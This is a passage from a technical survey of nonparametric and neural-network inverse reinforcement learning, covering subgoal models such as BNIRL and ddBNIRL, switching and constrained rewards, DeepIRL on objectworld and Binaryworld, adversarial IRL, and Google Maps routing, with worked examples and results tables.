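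The number of subgoals depends strongly on the confidence parameter. Michini recorded right turns of three radii and averaged the results of 50 trials at each setting. The method found one subgoal below a confidence of 10, about three between 10 and 60, and more above 60, where it treated small errors as deliberate. A higher confidence assumes a more skilled driver, so the number of manoeuvres inferred from the same recording depends on how skilled the driver is assumed to be. Michini's sensible solution is to have the driver repeat a single manoeuvre first, and to find the confidence at which a second subgoal begins to appear.

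### A set of subgoals without an order

BNIRL outputs a list of subgoals and assigns each observed action to one of them. It doesn't provide a rule for choosing a subgoal in a new situation, because the CRP prior depends only on how many actions each subgoal already has, not on where the agent is or what it has just done.

To predict an action in a new state, Michini and How pick the most likely group after marginalising over the possible actions, then follow its subgoal. But the action probabilities add up to 1 under every subgoal, so marginalising removes the likelihood and leaves only the CRP prior. The largest existing group is therefore chosen in every state. In the example with two corners, this is the group for the left corner, which has five of the seven actions. An agent one step from the right corner would walk away from it, and an agent at the demonstrator's starting point would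 go straight to the left corner without visiting the right one.

Drawing a new subgoal for each step, as the model does, would be no better. With the two groups fixed, the agent would head left at about 71% of steps and right at the other 29%, so it would go back and forth between the corners and rarely reproduce the demonstrator's orderly sequence.

Michini and How instead follow the subgoals as waypoints in the order of the demonstration, as the quadrotor did. This works well for repeating a task from a similar starting point. But the order comes from the recording, not the inferred model, so the agent cannot decide where to rejoin the sequence after a gust of wind or whether to revisit a subgoal. When the person moved at random between the corners of a square, there was no fixed order to copy.

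GPSRL fills part of this gap by turning each subgoal into an option, a small policy with rules for where it can start and stop. An option can start near any demonstrated state assigned to its subgoal, and it stops near the subgoal. In the example, the options for the left and right corners could both start in cells 3 and 4, and the model has no rule for choosing between them. No option can start far from the demonstrations.

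A model in which nearby or consecutive actions tend to share a subgoal can predict better in such places. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) adds this tendency to BNIRL's framework.

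## Subgoals and rewards that depend on place and time

BNIRL's prior ignores place and time, so two neighbouring states, or two successive steps, can easily be assigned unrelated subgoals. This makes it hard to tell a mistake from a change of plan. Suppose a demonstrator heading for one subgoal takes 20 steps, one of which is a slip in a direction that suits another subgoal with 10 actions already assigned to it. If the slip has probability 0.01 under the first subgoal and 0.9 under the second, the odds of assigning it to the second are 10 × 0.9 to 19 × 0.01, or about 47 to 1. A demonstrator is unlikely to change plans for a single step and then change back, but the prior doesn't penalise this.

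In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić and colleagues replace this prior with one that depends on the distance between states or the time between actions. They call the method ddBNIRL, for distance-dependent BNIRL.

### Links between customers

In a Chinese restaurant process, each customer chooses a table. In the distance-dependent version (ddCRP), each customer chooses another customer to sit with, or chooses nobody. Customers connected by a chain of links form a group. Customer i links to customer j with probability

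P(cᵢ = j) ∝ ν if i = j, and f(Δᵢⱼ) otherwise,

where Δᵢⱼ is the distance between them, f is a function that falls with distance, and ν sets how often customers choose nobody. A larger ν tends to give more groups.

If ν = 1 and f starts at 1 and halves with each step of distance, splitting four successive actions into {1, 2} and {3, 4} is about five times as likely as splitting them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. An ordinary CRP gives both splits the same probability.

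If f falls to zero, distant customers can rarely share a group directly. Some tasks require returning to the same subgoal from different directions, so Šošić and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to f when subgoals should be reusable.

The spatial version, ddBNIRL-S, treats every state as a customer, whether or not the demonstrator visited it. The distance from state i to state j is the expected number of steps by the best route. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall can therefore be far apart, and the method works even when states have no physical location. Every state has one subgoal, which an unvisited state gets through its links. To predict an action there, the method averages over posterior samples of the links and over the possible subgoals of the state's group.

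The temporal version, ddBNIRL-T, links recorded actions and uses the time between two actions as their distance, so the same state can have different subgoals at different times. The previous section's example, in which the demonstrator walks to the right corner and then back to the left one, requires this version. The demonstrator moves both right and left from cells 3 and 4, but ddBNIRL-S has to give each cell a single subgoal.

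A loop that never crosses itself doesn't need the temporal version, because ddBNIRL-S can give different parts of the loop different subgoals.

Prediction with ddBNIRL-T depends on knowing which phase of the task the agent is in. If a new agent works at half the demonstrator's speed, the recorded times will indicate the wrong phase. Šošić and colleagues note that a designer who knows the relevant context can instead add it to the state and use ddBNIRL-S. For the two-corner task, recording whether the agent has reached the right corner would be enough, though this would double the number of states.

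### A different model of mistakes

ddBNIRL also changes the likelihood. Discounting shrinks the differences between action values when a subgoal is far away, so the BIRL likelihood treats the demonstrator as less competent there. With γ = 0.9, a subgoal reward of 1 and a confidence of 3, a step towards a subgoal one cell away is 169 times as likely as a step directly away from it. For a subgoal 20 cells away, the ratio is only 2.

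BNIRL therefore favours subgoals near the recorded actions, even if the recording stopped too early. It also favours subgoals at the corners and edges of a grid, where an agent that sometimes moves in the wrong direction is stopped by the walls and so reaches the subgoal more often.

Šošić and colleagues rescale the values in each state to run from 0 to 1:

Q•(s,a) = (Q⋆(s,a) − min Q⋆(s,·)) / (max Q⋆(s,·) − min Q⋆(s,·)).

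The method then uses Q• in place of Q⋆, so the best action is always exp(η) times as likely as the worst, regardless of the distance to the subgoal or the size of its reward. If a pedestrian's recording stops halfway to the exit, the exit explains the steps about as well as the last recorded position does. But the exit must be a candidate subgoal, so the method must solve the MDP for unvisited states too.

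This rescaling also removes useful information. Suppose the two actions in one state are worth 5.00 and 4.99, and those in another are worth 5 and 0. The model makes the worse action equally unlikely in both states, although the mistake is much more serious in the second. The ordinary BIRL likelihood makes the worse action less likely in the second state than in the first.

### Merging and splitting groups

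The sampler never has to draw a subgoal. For a group C, it averages the probability of the group's actions over all candidate subgoals:

L(C) = Σ P(g) ∏ P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g).

It then removes one link at a time and draws a replacement. A link from i to j that would join two separate groups A and B has weight

f(Δᵢⱼ) · L(A ∪ B) / (L(A) · L(B)),

while a link within a group has weight f(Δᵢⱼ).

We can compute this ratio for the two-corner path from the action probabilities in the previous section's table, with the two corners as equally likely subgoals. If the first two actions (both to the right) are in separate groups, the ratio for joining them is about 2, because one subgoal explains both. The ratio for joining these two actions to the remaining five is about 0.0003.

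Removing one link can split a group, and drawing a new one can merge two groups, so a single update may reassign many actions. BNIRL's sampler reassigns actions one at a time, which is usually slower. Šošić and colleagues also add a step that infers the actions when only the states were recorded.

### Random environments and a robot arm

The main test of prediction used random MDPs with 100 states and 10 actions. The demonstrator chose the best action 90% of the time and a random worse one otherwise, and each demonstration was 10 steps long. Šošić and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and the number of states with a reward, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared ddBNIRL-S with both MaxEnt IRL and Abbeel and Ng's method, with a method that learns the policy without inferring any reward, and with two versions of BNIRL. One version was the original, and the other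 gave each new state the subgoal of the closest recorded action, but only after BNIRL had inferred the subgoals.

With few rewarded states, all the subgoal methods lost much less value than the other methods. With many rewarded states, both versions of BNIRL became much worse, but ddBNIRL-S still did better than every baseline. A small set of subgoals poorly describes a reward spread over many states, but ddBNIRL-S can cope because, in the extreme, it can give every state its own subgoal and so represent any fixed optimal policy.

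Šošić and colleagues conclude that using distances during inference, not just afterwards, is important. This is plausible, but ddBNIRL also has a different likelihood, so the comparison with BNIRL can't show how much each change contributed.

They also recorded a person guiding a KUKA robot arm by hand through eight tasks, and compared ddBNIRL-T with BNIRL on a grid of 1 cm cells. To score the methods, they divided each recording into segments by hand and treated the end of each segment as the true subgoal. The median distance between the inferred and true subgoals was on average more than 70% lower for ddBNIRL-T than for BNIRL. In most tasks, the median distance for ddBNIRL-T was about one grid cell.

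The researchers used their own judgement to decide the true subgoals, and they admit that the exact switching points are somewhat subjective. That subjectivity can't easily explain a 70% reduction. But both methods used the complete recording to choose subgoals, so the test measures how well they segment known behaviour rather than how well they predict new behaviour.

In another test with the arm, ddBNIRL-S learned a loop from four demonstrations. Its predictions were most uncertain in the middle of the loop, where there were no data. Šošić and colleagues also used this kind of uncertainty to request demonstrations on the random MDPs. In 200 runs, asking for an action in the most uncertain state reduced the loss faster than asking in a random state, for each of three different measures of uncertainty.

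### Hidden states that switch the reward

Knowing that successive actions tend to share a subgoal doesn't help predict which subgoal comes next. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes* (Surana and Srivastava, 2014) adds information about the order of subgoals by using a hidden state that selects the current MDP, and hence the reward. A table of transition probabilities describes how the hidden state changes from one time step to the next. For the courier in the previous section, the table could show that the customer usually comes after the depot.

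The number of rewards is unknown, so the table has no fixed size. Surana and Srivastava use a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process as the prior. "Hierarchical" means that every row of the table draws on the same unlimited list of rewards, and "sticky" means that the prior favours staying with the current one. In the standard form of this prior, the expected probability of going from reward j to reward k is

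(αbₖ + κ) / (α + κ) if k = j, and αbₖ / (α + κ) otherwise,

where bₖ is the overall share of reward k, α controls how closely the rows resemble these shares, and κ is the stickiness. Suppose that bₖ = 0.25, α = 2 and κ = 8. The expected probability of staying with reward k is then 0.85, and at that probability a phase lasts about seven steps on average. With κ = 0, the corresponding figures are 0.25 and 1.3 steps, so the model would switch far too often for most tasks.

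Surana and Srivastava use MCMC to infer the rewards and the switching together. They report that the model can learn, predict and classify complex behaviour in a simulated surveillance scenario. A simulation can't show whether people's goals change as the model assumes, with the next reward depending only on the current one. If a courier returns to the depot before each of two deliveries, the model can't use the first delivery to predict the second unless it treats the two depot visits as different hidden states.

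In *Nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning*, Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015) aim to learn reusable robot skills from several unsegmented demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator optimises a separate reward function during each skill. According to Šošić and colleagues, the method extends Surana and Srivastava's model with a beta process, which gives each demonstration its own subset of a shared, unlimited collection of skills.

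The beta process prior is closely related to BNP-FIRL's prior. It implies an Indian buffet process in which the demonstrations are the customers and the skills are the dishes. If each demonstration uses three skills on average, ten demonstrations are expected to use about 8.8 distinct skills, compared with 30 if none were shared. All the demonstrations that use a skill provide evidence about its reward, so the method can learn a skill that appears only briefly in each.

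The model outputs a segmentation and a reward function for each skill, and these rewards can be more complex than a single goal state. Šošić and colleagues consider the model highly flexible but computationally demanding, because every sampling step involves several rounds of IRL. ddBNIRL avoids this repeated computation because, like BNIRL, it solves its MDPs before sampling begins.

### Subgoals with constraints

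A robot that passes a clamp along a pipe has to keep the clamp aligned with the pipe throughout. A list of positions doesn't express this requirement, and positions from a straight pipe are useless for a bent one. Park and colleagues therefore give each group of actions both a subgoal and a set of constraints of the form

|fᵢ(s) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ ζ,

where fᵢ is a feature such as the angle between the clamp and the pipe, f̂ᵢ is its average over the actions in the group, and ζ is a tolerance that they set by experiment. The model gives any move that would violate an active constraint a probability of zero and rescales the probabilities of the remaining moves. The prior on groups is BNIRL's CRP, and the sampler draws each group's subgoal and constraints together. To limit the search, a group has either all the candidate constraints or none.

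In a simple navigation experiment, Park and colleagues trained their method and BNIRL on one demonstration of a winding passage, then tested both in 1,000 random passages. Their method with constraints produced paths closer to the desired ones than BNIRL did with either 2 or 16 subgoals.

In the harder clamp test, each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe, and the same trajectory optimiser then turned each method's output into a continuous motion. The table gives the number of successes from 100 random starting positions in simulation.

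| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL, 3 subgoals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BNIRL, 17 subgoals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraints, 2 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| Constraints, 8 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

Extra subgoals didn't help BNIRL, while two subgoals with constraints were enough for nearly every pipe. The experiment does test transfer, and the difference is far too large to be noise. Park and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a physical robot arm, which passed the clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a hole.

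Much of this success depends on the choice of features. They all describe the clamp relative to the pipe, so "aligned with the pipe" has the same value in a straight section and a bend. The clamp's direction in the room also stays constant along a straight pipe, so if the features had included it, the method could have learned it as a constraint and failed at the first bend. With a single demonstration, the method can't tell whether the demonstrator had to keep a feature constant or it just happened to stay constant.

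A constraint is also absolute, so it can't represent something the demonstrator avoids but would accept for a good enough reason. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) also points out that the method needs predefined boundaries for every feature, and that if these can vary independently, the number of value calculations grows exponentially with the number of features. With five features and ten possible boundaries for each, there are 100,000 combinations for every subgoal. The paper describes a way to make the number of value calculations independent of the number of features.

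### Rewards with memory

A reward can also depend on what has already happened. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a reward machine, which has a small set of internal states. Certain events switch the machine from one state to another, and the current state determines the reward. A machine for the courier could reward reaching the customer only after a visit to the depot, then reward going home only after the delivery. Because events trigger these changes, a slow courier still switches goals at the right moment.

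Topper and colleagues extend BIRL by adding the history to the demonstrations and searching for the most probable machine with modified simulated annealing. They report good performance under the inferred reward and favourable results against a method that learns only yes-or-no rewards of this kind. Their method produces a single estimate, so it doesn't provide the uncertainty that ddBNIRL uses to request demonstrations.

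An animal's current state alone often doesn't explain its choices, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) combines changing rewards with decisions that depend on the past.

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) replace the memoryless table of a standard switching model with a small recurrent neural network, which uses information from earlier steps to estimate the probability of each intention at every step. Their method, PRISM, fits the network and K reward functions by EM. They prove that the reward part of the problem separates into K independent problems with closed-form solutions, so each round of EM takes relatively little computation. PRISM had the highest likelihood on held-out data in all their tests.

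Sheng and colleagues suggest that their model's better predictions are evidence of discrete goal switching in both animals and artificial agents. This evidence is weak, because a model with several fixed rewards can also approximate preferences that change gradually.

### How many goals?

The models differ in where they allow the reward to change and in how they set the number of goals or rewards. The table includes *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers how many kinds of behaviour a data set contains but, like DPM-BIRL, assumes that each trajectory contains only one.

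| Model | Where the reward can change | Number of goals or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ddBNIRL-S | Between states | Inferred |
| ddBNIRL-T | Between recorded actions | Inferred |
| Surana and Srivastava | Between time steps | Inferred |
| Ranchod and colleagues | Between segments | Inferred |
| Park and colleagues | Between recorded actions | Inferred |
| *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Between trajectories | Inferred |
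| PRISM | Between time steps | Fixed at K during fitting |

The inferred number of subgoals can depend heavily on the concentration parameter. In the clamp test, Park and colleagues raised this parameter from 0.001 to 10 while using the same single demonstration. The number of subgoals rose from 3 to 17 for BNIRL and from 2 to 8 for the model with constraints, but the success rates hardly changed. The inferred number is therefore weak evidence of how many goals the demonstrator had.

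*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids a concentration parameter by looking for the reward sequence with the fewest switches. It considers fixed-length tasks in which the reward may differ at every step, which makes the ambiguity much worse. Cao and colleagues argue that the policy leaves one value per state undetermined, and here each time step has its own set of these values. A 20-step task on a grid with 1,024 states has 20,480 of them.

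The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a reward with the fewest switches, along with guarantees that account for errors in estimating the policy from a finite sample. But the algorithm needs an estimate of the policy at every time step, which a single demonstration can't provide. The smallest number of switches is also only a lower bound on how often the demonstrator's reward changed, because if two successive goals call for the same actions, the algorithm doesn't need a switch between them.

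## Neural-network rewards against kernels and conjunctions (deep maximum-entropy IRL)

A neural network is parametric because it has a fixed number of weights, but a large enough network can approximate almost any function of its inputs. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner use a network as the reward function and keep the MaxEnt model of the demonstrator. They compare this method, DeepIRL, with GPIRL and BNP-FIRL.

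### Expert visits minus expected visits

Suppose that moves always succeed, there is no discounting, and every demonstration runs from a start to a goal. The MaxEnt model then gives a path τ the log probability

log P(τ|r) = Σ n(s) r(s) − log Z,

where n(s) is the number of times the path visits state s, and Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths. If r(s) rises slightly, the first term rises at the rate n(s). The second term, log Z, rises at the rate at which a soft-optimal agent with reward r would be expected to visit s. Adding up over all demonstrations gives

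∂ log P(D|r) / ∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − μ_r(s),

where μ_D(s) counts the demonstrators' visits to s and μ_r(s) is the number expected under the current reward. If demonstrators visit a state more often than the model predicts, its reward should go up. (When moves can go astray, the formula holds only on average, because luck in the recorded moves also affects μ_D.)

The network's weights θ determine the rewards of all states together, so the chain rule gives

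∂ log P(D|r) / ∂θ = Σ (μ_D(s) − μ_r(s)) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

Backpropagation computes the last factor. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, that factor is the feature's value for each weight, and the formula becomes the update for linear MaxEnt IRL. Linear MaxEnt is therefore the special case of a network with one linear output and no hidden layers.

### One training iteration

Each iteration of DeepIRL has five steps:

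1. Run the network on the features of every state to get the rewards.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation under these rewards to get a policy.
3. Start an agent where the demonstrations start, follow the policy's probabilities forward through the MDP, and add up the expected visits to each state.
4. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrators' visits.
5. Backpropagate the differences through the network and update its weights.

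The reward from the first section gives a small example. It is 1 near both A and B, −2 near A alone and 0 elsewhere. The inputs A and B are each 1 when the place is near that landmark and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, A) and h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), and its output r = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ matches the true reward when v₁ = −2 and v₂ = 3. In this example, 20 demonstrators each choose one of the four kinds of place, v₁ and v₂ start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The hidden units stay fixed to keep the arithmetic short.

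| State | Actual visits | Expected at first | Difference | Updated reward | Expected after update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 5 | +6 | 0.8 | 8.2 | +2.8 |
| A alone | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0.2 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| B alone | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3.7 | +0.3 |
| Neither | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3.7 | +0.3 |

Only the first state activates h₂, so the gradient for v₂ is 6. Both states near A activate h₁, so the gradient for v₁ is 6 − 4 = 2. The first update raises the reward for the state near A alone, which the demonstrators avoid, because it shares a hidden unit with the best state. In the second iteration, the gradient for v₁ is about −0.7 and the error begins to shrink. The updates end with rewards of about 1.0 for both and −1.4 for A alone, where the expected visits match the actual ones. Twenty choices are too few to recover the reward of −2 for A alone.

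In a real network, training also changes the hidden units' weights, so the network has to learn the combination "A and B". Training can therefore stop at a local optimum, as it can in GPIRL.

### What takes the place of the kernel

DeepIRL maximises log P(D|r) + log P(θ). The second term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its usual form, −(λ/2) Σ θᵢ², is equivalent to a normal prior on every weight with mean zero and variance 1/λ. DeepIRL therefore produces a MAP estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

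GPIRL also returns a MAP estimate, so the two methods differ mainly in their priors. A kernel directly specifies how strongly the rewards of two states covary. In a network, this covariance depends indirectly on the depth, width and weight-decay strength. A designer who believes that similar states have similar rewards can easily encode this in a kernel but has no simple way to do so in a prior on weights.

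### Objectworld again

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner used a network with two hidden layers for their main tests. The demonstrators took random actions 30% of the time, which does not match the model of behaviour that GPIRL and DeepIRL share.

On objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to do equally well, with both continuous and discrete features. The authors expect the need for extra data to be unimportant for robots that collect it automatically. That is reasonable for a car that records every trip, but not for a robot arm that a person has to guide by hand.

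Objectworld therefore gives no reason to prefer a network. States at similar distances from its coloured objects usually have similar rewards, which is what GPIRL's kernel assumes.

### Binaryworld: four blue cells or five

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner designed a second benchmark, Binaryworld, in which this assumption fails. Every cell on a grid is randomly red or blue. A state's features are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Later versions of the benchmark use +1 and −1 for the positive and negative rewards.

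The network did best on both the training grids and new ones. Linear MaxEnt, GPIRL and BNP-FIRL all did worse, for different reasons.

A weighted sum fits the reward poorly because each cell's colour alone is barely related to it. The average reward is −0.05 among patterns whose centre cell is blue and +0.05 among those whose centre cell is red, and the same is true of the other eight cells. If all patterns are equally common, the best weighted sum accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the reward.

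GPIRL can represent any reward on these patterns, but its kernel generalises in the wrong direction. A pattern with four blue cells has a reward of +1, but changing one of its red cells to blue makes the reward −1. For a pattern with four blue cells, the table compares the average reward of all the patterns that differ from it in a given number of cells with the reward a GP would predict for them from that pattern alone, using a variance and feature weights of 1.

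| Cells changed | Patterns | With four blue | With five blue | Average reward | GP prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | −0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 36 | 20 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 84 | 0 | 40 | −0.48 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 126 | 60 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The average reward changes sign with each added cell, while the prediction stays positive and shrinks. None of the nine closest patterns has the same reward as the original.

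Learning the feature weights can't fix this. All nine cells matter equally, so GPIRL can't drop any of them. Raising every weight to 8 reduces the correlation between neighbouring patterns to 0.02, which removes the misleading predictions but leaves nothing to generalise from, so GPIRL has to learn the 512 patterns one by one. This is consistent with Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner's observation that GPIRL got the reward right for some patterns it had seen, but was inaccurate on unseen patterns and too smooth overall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) also tested GPIRL on Binaryworld. GPIRL did satisfactorily on the training grids but much worse than the paper's own stacked GP model on new ones.

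The problem is the representation, not Gaussian processes themselves. If the designer replaces the nine colours with a single feature, the number of blue cells, the reward depends only on a number from 0 to 9. A GP with a short enough length scale can then learn the reward from a few examples of each value. A linear method could also represent it with two yes-or-no features, one for exactly four blue cells and one for exactly five.

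BNP-FIRL fails because it needs many conjunctions to represent a count. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner state that an accurate reward would need 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions, one for each pattern, but 252 are enough. Only patterns with four or five blue cells out of nine have a nonzero reward, and there are 126 of each. The method can leave out conjunctions for the other 260 patterns because their weights would be zero.

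Even 252 is far more than the expected number of composite features under BNP-FIRL's prior, which is 2.8 with nine atomic features and α = 1. The sampler also builds conjunctions one condition at a time, and here a single condition explains almost nothing. With atomic features such as "at least four blue", two conjunctions would be enough.

A network can count cheaply. If n is the number of blue cells and hₖ = max(0, n − k), then

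r = h₃ − 3h₄ + 3h₅ − h₆

equals 1 at n = 4, −1 at n = 5 and 0 everywhere else. Each hidden unit adds up the nine colours and subtracts a constant, so four units can represent the whole reward. This shows only that a small network can express the rule. The experiment adds that training can find a good approximation from demonstrations.

Binaryworld is thus good evidence that a network can learn a useful feature the designer did not supply, but weak evidence about real rewards, which seldom reverse when one more neighbouring cell changes colour. The DeepIRL paper used the benchmark to expose a weakness of the older methods, just as the GPIRL paper had used objectworld to expose the weakness of linear rewards.

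### Learning from the raw grid

Both benchmarks provide features already computed from each cell's surroundings. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner also gave the network the raw grid, which records only what is in each cell. They used convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position and can learn spatial features such as "a red object nearby". The network had five layers, with 3 × 3 filters in the first two.

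This version needed more demonstrations because it had more weights to learn, but its performance approached that of the version with ready-made features. It was unlikely to outperform that version because the true reward is a direct function of those features.

Two 3 × 3 layers cover a 5 × 5 area, so a cell's reward can depend only on objects within two cells in each direction. That is enough for Binaryworld, but the objectworld rule extends to three cells. Either the network learned an approximation or the published description leaves out part of the design.

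### Sampling paths instead of solving the MDP

DeepIRL still has to solve the soft Bellman equation in every iteration, which is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the 2015 tests covered only simple domains where an exact solution is feasible.

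Finn, Levine and Abbeel removed this requirement in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). They train a network to output a cost, the negative of a reward, and estimate log Z from M sampled paths instead of all possible ones. The quantity to minimise is

(average cost of the demonstrations) + log [(1/M) Σ zⱼ exp(−cost of path j)],

where zⱼ corrects for how likely the sampler was to produce path j. The samples come from a controller that the method improves along with the cost. As the controller gets better, it produces more of the low-cost paths that dominate the sum.

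On a real robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, *Guided Cost Learning* learned to place a plate in a dish rack every time and to pour almonds into a cup with a success rate of 84.7%. An earlier sampling method with the same kind of network scored 0% on the plate task and 10% on pouring. *Guided Cost Learning* scored 0% on pouring when a simpler cost function replaced the network, so that task required both the sampler and the network.

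The learned cost was less useful on its own. When Finn, Levine and Abbeel kept the pouring cost fixed and trained a new controller for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. They reached 84.7% by continuing to learn the cost while training on the new position. They observe that one can keep the controller and discard the cost, but this defeats the purpose of IRL for anyone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

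The network also needed extra penalties, one to discourage costs that fluctuate rapidly along a path and another to encourage the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration. These penalties encode assumptions about the reward, much as a kernel does. An attempt to learn the cost directly from image pixels failed, so the pouring task used visual features from a separately trained network.

### Separating the reward from the dynamics

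Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, trains a second function to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's. This function, the discriminator, has the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a network. The learner in turn tries to make its actions indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. When it succeeds, D is ½ everywhere and f(s,a) = log π(a|s).

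This is the uninformative reward that Cao and colleagues' theorem gives when all the state values v are zero. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term h absorbs the part that depends on the environment's dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further condition, and the true reward depends only on the state, then g provably recovers the true reward up to a constant.

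In experiments, AIRL matched GAIL, an adversarial method that learns only a policy, at plain imitation and did much better when the dynamics changed after training. This advantage came from restricting the reward to a function of the state, rather than from the neural network. GPIRL and BNP-FIRL already had this restriction, but running them on such high-dimensional tasks would have required replacing their solvers.

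### From a golf cart to Google Maps

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, applied DeepIRL to real driving. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. The recordings produced more than 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long. The network's input was a grid of 10,000 cells, each with three numbers computed from laser scans: average height, height variance, and whether the scanner had seen the cell.

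They compared three networks with the hand-designed cost map that their vehicles used. To measure how well each cost map recognised drivable paths, they set its threshold to reject all of a set of artificial collision paths.

| Measure (lower is better) | Standard network | With pooling | Multi-scale | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood | 69.35 | 69.73 | 65.39 | 78.13 |
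| Distance from human path | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.284 |
| Drivable paths rejected | 47.1% | 100% | 20.6% | 44.1% |

All three networks predicted human paths better than the hand-designed map, but only the multi-scale network also beat it at recognising drivable paths. The choice of architecture mattered a great deal, and it has the same role as the choice of kernel in GPIRL.

When one laser scanner was tilted out of calibration, the hand-designed map rejected 97.1% of drivable paths and the multi-scale network rejected 52.5%. People had driven over the resulting false obstacles, so the network could learn that they were harmless.

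These comparisons probably make the networks look better than they are. The trajectories partly overlap, and Wulfmeier and colleagues split them randomly into training and test sets, so some test paths may cover the same ground as training paths. They also argue that this much data could make GPIRL intractable, but they did not run GPIRL on it.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) better tests what a neural network adds, because it compares several forms of reward on the same trips. The road network has 200 million states, and the features include travel time, distance, road type and surface. The table shows results for nine metropolitan areas when the demonstrator follows the MaxEnt model. A route counts as correct only if it matches the traveller's route exactly.

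| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Correct, driving | Correct, two-wheelers | Negative log likelihood, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3,900 | 45.2% | 49.1% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 3.73 |
| One parameter per graph edge | 360 million | 49.2% | 54.0% | 26.75 |
| Network plus edge parameters | about 360 million | 50.1% | 54.9% | 2.89 |

The network on its own raised driving accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over a weighted sum. Giving every edge (a connection between two road segments) its own parameter raised it by 4 points. These separate parameters can't generalise to new roads, but that hardly matters with 110 million training trips. One of them corrected a map error in Nottingham, where the map marked a usable road as private because of a gate that is never closed. A function of the recorded features could have found this error only if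 the features singled out that road.

The network improved the likelihood, especially when combined with the edge parameters, so it helped to predict how travellers spread over alternative routes. But a nonlinear reward was not the main source of accuracy in the largest published application of IRL. The choice between the BIRL and MaxEnt models of the demonstrator mattered even less, as both predicted 45.2% of driving routes correctly with a weighted-sum reward.

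The study also gives a practical reason to learn a reward rather than a policy. A route-finding policy must differ for every destination, but a reward needs only one number per edge, which Google can compute in advance. A fast search algorithm can then find the best route for any request.

### Why practice changed

Most researchers' move to neural networks had more to do with the problems they wanted to solve and the tools they had than with the 2015 test results. In those tests, GPIRL needed less data than the networks on Objectworld, and one better-chosen feature would have fixed its poor performance on Binaryworld.

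The best reason to use a neural-network reward is to handle raw inputs such as laser scans and images. These have thousands of numbers, and two images can be close pixel by pixel but differ in whether a pedestrian is on the road. A standard kernel on pixels would then mislead, as a kernel on Binaryworld's cells does, and nobody can supply a feature equivalent to the blue-cell count. Fu and colleagues likewise object that the GP approach still leaves the designer to find features.

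Large state spaces are a weaker reason to use a neural-network reward. The difficulty of solving the MDP limited early IRL as much as its linear and simple nonlinear rewards did, and a network does not reduce that difficulty. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the limits to the rewards. *Guided Cost Learning* removed the MDP obstacle by sampling, and the Google Maps team removed it by compressing the road graph, dividing it into regions and using a planner that needed less computation. All of these methods would work with other rewards, and Levine and Koltun had already used a GP reward for continuous motion in 2012.

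A GP becomes slow when a complicated reward needs many inducing points, whereas the time a trained network takes to compute a reward does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

Networks also had an advantage in software and hardware. Standard deep-learning libraries provide backpropagation, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel describe their algorithm as easy to implement in most of them. Networks also suit the processors these libraries run on, which work on large matrices in parallel. According to the Google Maps paper, real-time dynamic programming, which Michini used to speed up BNIRL, is a poor match for such hardware.

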